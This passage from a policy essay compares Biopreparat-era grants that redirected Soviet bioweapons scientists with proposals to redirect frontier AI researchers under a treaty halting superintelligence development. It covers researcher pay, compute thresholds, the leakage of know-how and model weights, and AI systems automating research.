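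Russia began to describe such laboratories as weapons sites. In 2010 it claimed that the Pentagon was installing biological weapons laboratories in Georgia, and in March 2022, just after invading Ukraine, it made similar claims about that country. Gronvall and Attal-Juncqua call both claims false and part of a disinformation campaign that goes back to the Soviet story that the American military had created HIV.

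Several features of the programme made the accusation easy to make. A defence ministry funded it, its laboratories held dangerous microbes because they had to diagnose the diseases they cause, and several of the laboratories were near Russia's borders. Some Russian officials may have believed the accusation, since their own country had once hidden a weapons programme behind vaccine research, but it also helped to justify the war.

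American officials revived it in 2026. On 12 June Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced evidence of US funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) says that laboratories in Ukraine may be at risk because of the war, and cites an earlier intelligence warning that one of them probably held dangerous microbes and was vulnerable to Russian attack or seizure. In a social media post quoted by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Gabbard wrote that some of the laboratories had done "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that can make a microbe more harmful, with little oversight. According to the blog, one of the declassified documents was about laboratories supported by Cooperative Threat Reduction.

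A week later the head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, Alexei Rtishchev, said the documents supported Moscow's allegations. *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Rtishchev pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories where studies had involved plague, anthrax and other dangerous infections. The Russian ministry called this further evidence that Ukraine had broken the convention.

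The Biological Weapons Convention allows peaceful research on dangerous microbes. Both the funding and the risk of a Russian attack are consistent with ordinary public-health work, so neither shows that there was a weapons programme. If some laboratories did carry out badly supervised gain-of-function experiments, that would be a serious safety problem, but showing that the experiments were part of a weapons programme would require evidence of a hostile purpose.

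The network was not much of a secret either. Yeh and colleagues wrote in a scientific journal in 2019 that the Pentagon's programme was active in more than 40 countries. The release still accused powerful people of covering up the laboratories' existence. The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) quotes this charge in an article accusing Gabbard of echoing Russian disinformation. A Ukrainian ministry asked people to rely on international consultations and "verified facts", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kyiv comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs" in Ukraine* (2026).

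In 2022 Russia called those consultations, a formal meeting of the convention's members, to discuss its allegations. The United Nations had said it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, though it had no inspectors who could check. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

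## How far does the case apply to AI researchers?

A government that stopped a large AI project could learn from the Biopreparat case, but it could not simply copy the grants. AI researchers are far richer than Russian biologists were in the 1990s, and the companies most eager to hire them are building the technology the government would be trying to stop.

No government seems to have tried to redirect AI researchers on a large scale, so the evidence comes from the job market and from proposals. The most detailed proposal is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt this work, led by the United States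 and China. Experts disagree about how dangerous such AI would be, and redirecting researchers becomes a practical question only once a government decides that the danger justifies stopping the work.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It differs from Biopreparat on most of the conditions that mattered in Russia:

| Condition | Biopreparat's scientists | Frontier AI researchers in 2026 |
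|---|---|---|
| Are they short of income? | Yes, severely | No, though a halt would remove many of the best-paid jobs |
| Can harmful skill be separated from civilian skill? | Partly | Hardly at all at the frontier; more easily in narrow applications |
| Does capability leave with a person? | Partly, but much of it belonged to teams | Partly, but anyone who holds the code and the trained model can copy them |
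| Does the home state consent? | For a time, and never for the military institutes | Unknown |
| Can outsiders see the new work? | At the aided institutes, while access lasted | They can see large data centres but not ideas |

### What could a grant buy?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculates this as $107,000 per worker each month, or about $1.3 million a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that $1.1 billion of the total was stock, which leaves roughly $450,000 a year in pay, benefits and payroll taxes for each of the 5,300 employees.

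OpenAI's British company had 110 employees in 2025, who cost an average of about £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million a year earlier, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Those averages cover all staff, and researchers probably earn more. The London office also has sales and government-affairs teams, but the largest packages go to AI researchers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026).

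Pay is lower in China but has risen quickly. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article based largely on interviews with researchers and recruiters, reports that an ordinary researcher at a large company earns 2–3 million yuan a year ($300,000–450,000). Doctoral interns in the most sought-after fields can earn as much in two days as they would have in a month two years earlier.

The American programmes of the 1990s spent about $5,800 per participant over six years. That would cover the cost of the average Anthropic employee for less than two days, or less than four if doubled to allow for inflation.

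Relative pay is a fairer comparison. An ISTC grant was worth four to seven times the average institute salary. To offer the same multiple of Anthropic's average pay, a government would have to pay each researcher $5–9 million a year.

Redirection grants never had to match the best offer a scientist could get, because they mostly helped people who already wanted to stay in Russia and needed to feed a family. Well-paid AI researchers can already support their families, and many have savings. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). A grant would have to attract them with something other than money, such as interesting problems or access to computing power.

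However, today's salaries might fall after a halt. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies set pay by how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, although a spokesman denied that anyone had received that much. If the race ended, companies would have no reason to pay such a premium.

A treaty that stopped frontier development everywhere would end much of that race. Unsold shares in AI companies would probably lose value too. The researchers would still be highly employable, but a government salary would compare much better with their other legal offers than it does now.

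### When the civilian job is the problem

A scientist at Gvardeyskiy who had studied livestock viruses for the military could spend the rest of a career making veterinary vaccines. This work kept some useful skills in practice, but a better cattle vaccine did not bring anyone much closer to a weapon.

An AI researcher who leaves a halted project for an ordinary commercial job may continue the same work. Customers pay for models that reason better and can work on software for longer without help. A model that writes software well can also help build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not do this.

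The central difference from Biopreparat is that AI companies have a strong commercial reason to improve the general ability of AI systems, which is what a treaty would limit. A biologist who took a job at a vaccine company had largely left weapons work, because the company had no commercial reason to improve a weapon. The large civilian market for AI skills would mostly draw researchers back to frontier work, even though it seems to make redirection easy.

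Scher and colleagues want governments to use a halt to study alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Many frontier researchers could do this safety research and would probably enjoy it. But it has the same drawback as the Defense Department's projects on dangerous pathogens in Russia, because it uses the experts' most sensitive knowledge and keeps them in practice. Someone who has spent ten years studying how advanced models work would be well prepared to build one.

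### Where could governments draw the line?

Work on narrow applications carries less risk, because a system that reads medical scans well may be unable to write a program or plan a project. Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft therefore permits and encourages work on specific uses, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and robots for particular tasks. It restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power needed to build it.

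Borderline cases are harder. Engineers at a medical company might find a cheaper way to train their model, perhaps without knowing in advance that the same method could work for a general one. The draft would create an international office to rule on doubtful cases and change the categories as the science developed. It would also require each country to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

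Researchers also move easily between scientific and general AI. John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for work on AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Jumper left for Anthropic in June 2026 and two other AlphaFold researchers followed. These moves suggest that a researcher whom a government moved into protein research could return to frontier AI without much retraining, though they don't show that protein research makes general AI more dangerous.

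Computing power is easier to measure than the purpose of a project. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years.

A fixed limit on the computing used in a training run becomes less useful as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes 243 times as much computing. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

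The draft also allows inspectors to test any finished model trained within the limits, so they could check whether a supposedly medical system had general abilities. But no measurement of an AI system is as conclusive as those used in nuclear arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned, by using a detector to measure the neutrons they gave off.

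A limit on computing power, combined with tests, would probably catch a large general model that a company passed off as a medical one, but it would do much less to catch an engineer who developed a better training method and kept it secret.

### What does a researcher take to a new job?

AI companies hire experienced people partly for what Chinese researchers call "recipes". A recipe covers how large to make a model, how to mix its training data and which tricks work, much of it learned from expensive failures. 智能涌现 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text and joined ByteDance in 2024. ByteDance soon made a breakthrough in this field. 智能涌现 also reports that some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews.

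These stories come mainly from industry insiders and recruiters, who benefit from making individuals sound valuable. But the high turnover suggests that recipes do spread. 宁 cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years, partly because the company's staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

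Estimates of how many people matter vary widely, as they did for Biopreparat. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. The head of an Amazon research laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A Chinese recruiter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale training. The lower figures count people who could lead a project, but a rival could also learn a lot by hiring several less senior people.

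Unlike most biological know-how, much of an AI project also exists as files, most importantly the program code and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the code and weights gets a working model without hiring any of the people who built it. If all the researchers leave, the company still has the weights. Biopreparat's pathogen collections also remained when scientists left, but a frozen microbe did not contain the skill needed to turn it into a weapon.

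Secrecy may give only limited protection. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a study by Ord of how Soviet spies got atomic bomb secrets out of the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under the same level of security.

Someone who knows how a model was trained, or has stolen a copy of its weights, still needs chips to build a better one. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, and satellites can spot a data centre with more than about 10,000. Controlling chips therefore lets governments limit what an emigrant could achieve, even if they do not know where the emigrant has gone. This is harder in biology, where most of the equipment is dual-use.

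### If AI does the research

The value of individual experts may fall as AI takes over their work. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is very large.

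Employers still act as though they need people. Anthropic was hiring quickly while Claude took over the coding, and it could afford to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee for the year to September. For a while, automation could even make the best researchers more valuable, because each can direct a large amount of work by AI systems.

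If the trend continues, though, redirecting people will achieve less, because more of the expertise will be in the model. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running their existing models during a halt, partly because the AI systems of August 2025 were not obviously able to do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of one company's AI research. If a halt redirected the researchers but left such models running with plenty of chips, much of the research capacity might remain.

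In biology, by contrast, the 2026 trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI on the core laboratory tasks. Growing a virus requires manual skill and physical materials, while most AI research takes place on computers, where an AI system can do the work itself.

### What do the proposed agreements offer researchers?

Scher and colleagues provide in much more detail for watching researchers than for employing them:

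- Article VIII forbids governments to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The ban on teaching covers a route that ISTC grants left open.
- Article IX requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and can punish violations. The United States and China could interview former frontier researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.
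- Article X protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them and their families asylum.

None of these articles guarantees a displaced researcher a salary, retraining or a job. Owners of AI chips might get more help, because an appendix suggests that governments could buy their chips or subsidise electricity for those who move them to monitored sites.

In the commentary on Article IX, Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, and as evidence that incentives can complement penalties for experts whom the treaty puts out of work. They describe the ISTC as a programme for nuclear scientists and do not discuss its work with biologists.

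The Biopreparat case is a weak precedent for monitoring AI researchers, because its funders rarely kept track of scientists after a project ended. It is a better guide to incentives, which the draft leaves to individual governments.

Other recent work on AI agreements discusses biological weapons for different purposes. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, study the Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme, and conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification. The incentives they describe are for countries, such as help with peaceful uses of a technology. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how countries can leave the convention. Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear policy as a stand-in for biological weapons policy to keep their argument simple.

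No published proposal seems to use Biopreparat as a model for redirecting AI researchers. A joint international project might employ people from rival teams, and Hatz notes proposals for AI research modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. But a joint project at the frontier of AI would continue the work that Scher and colleagues want to stop, so it would suit a government worried about national rivalry better than one worried about the technology itself.

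The draft does improve on the ISTC in one respect, because the United States and China could each question the other's researchers. The researchers' own government could watch the interviews. Either country could still withdraw with 12 months' notice, so outsiders could lose access under the draft too.

### Objections to comparing AI with weapons

Some critics think weapons are a poor guide to AI in general. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the main objections. A nuclear weapon is a specific military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the risks. Fujimoto and Benz raise several of the same points, although they support arms control for military AI.

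Some of these objections apply less to biology. Like AI, biotechnology has a huge civilian market and is hard to police, so Biopreparat is a better comparison for AI than a nuclear warhead laboratory is.

Private employment still limits how far the case applies to AI researchers. They can resign and join a competitor or start a company, whereas Biopreparat's scientists depended on one state employer. Biological weapons were also already illegal, but no treaty bans frontier AI. AI researchers who have broken no rule may see little reason to accept the kind of pledge that Russian institutes gave in return for grants.

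Hatz replies that differences can make a comparison useful. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, that is worth knowing in advance. Likewise, someone who knew only that ISTC grants were cheap and popular might propose them for AI researchers without noticing that the grants depended on the poverty of former Soviet scientists.

### A halted project with 500 researchers

If a government halted a frontier project and 500 researchers needed other work, they would be about a tenth of the 5,000 researchers at leading companies.

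Identifying the researchers would be much easier than it was in Russia. AI companies often publish the names of the people who worked on a model, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470. If about 300 of the world's 5,000 researchers are critical, an average project of this size would have 30 of them. The government could concentrate on those 30, but the others would also know parts of the recipe, as would people who had already left. That last group could be large, since Meta lost more research scientists in one year than this whole project employs.

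The value of paying them depends mainly on whether other countries halt as well. If only one country does, foreign companies can legally hire all 500 researchers. Matching Anthropic's average pay, including stock, would cost about $640 million a year, more than four times the total that American agencies had spent on Russian biology through the ISTC by 2012. Some researchers would still leave because they wanted to work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Hiring some of the 500 could help it catch up sooner.

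If the United States and China both halted, the best-paid legal jobs would disappear in both countries. The main buyers of frontier skills would then be secret projects and countries outside the agreement, which is much closer to Russia's situation in 1992. Paying 500 people $450,000 each, the cash part of Anthropic's average pay, would cost about $225 million a year, and many researchers would probably accept less. By comparison, the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and AI chips. Redirection could well be worth paying for in this case, even if it kept only a few people out of a secret project.

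The government would then have to decide where the researchers should work. The simplest option would be to turn the whole project into a medical AI laboratory, but this would keep the team together, as the grants did at Vector and Obolensk. If the team still had its chips, it could quickly resume frontier work. Moving people to hospitals, drug companies and universities would make that harder, but inspectors would have many more workplaces to visit.

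A government that expected the halt to be temporary might prefer to keep the team together. Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing them. He warns that under a simple time limit, developers might use the last part of the period to prepare for a restart. Other countries could reasonably see an intact team as a sign that the government was planning to restart the work.

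The weights and code would also remain after all 500 had found new jobs. A few remaining staff could use an existing model to continue part of the research, so the government would need to secure the weights and limit access to chips before arranging most of the new jobs.

Researchers who took jobs in narrow applications would be fairly easy to monitor, because auditors could visit their employers and inspectors could test their models. It would be harder to monitor someone who had sold their shares, retired and kept working at home. In Russia, scientists accepted timesheets and foreign visitors because they needed the grant money. A rich AI researcher could turn down both the grant and the monitoring that came with it. Any monitoring would then have to be compulsory, and only the researcher's home state could impose it.
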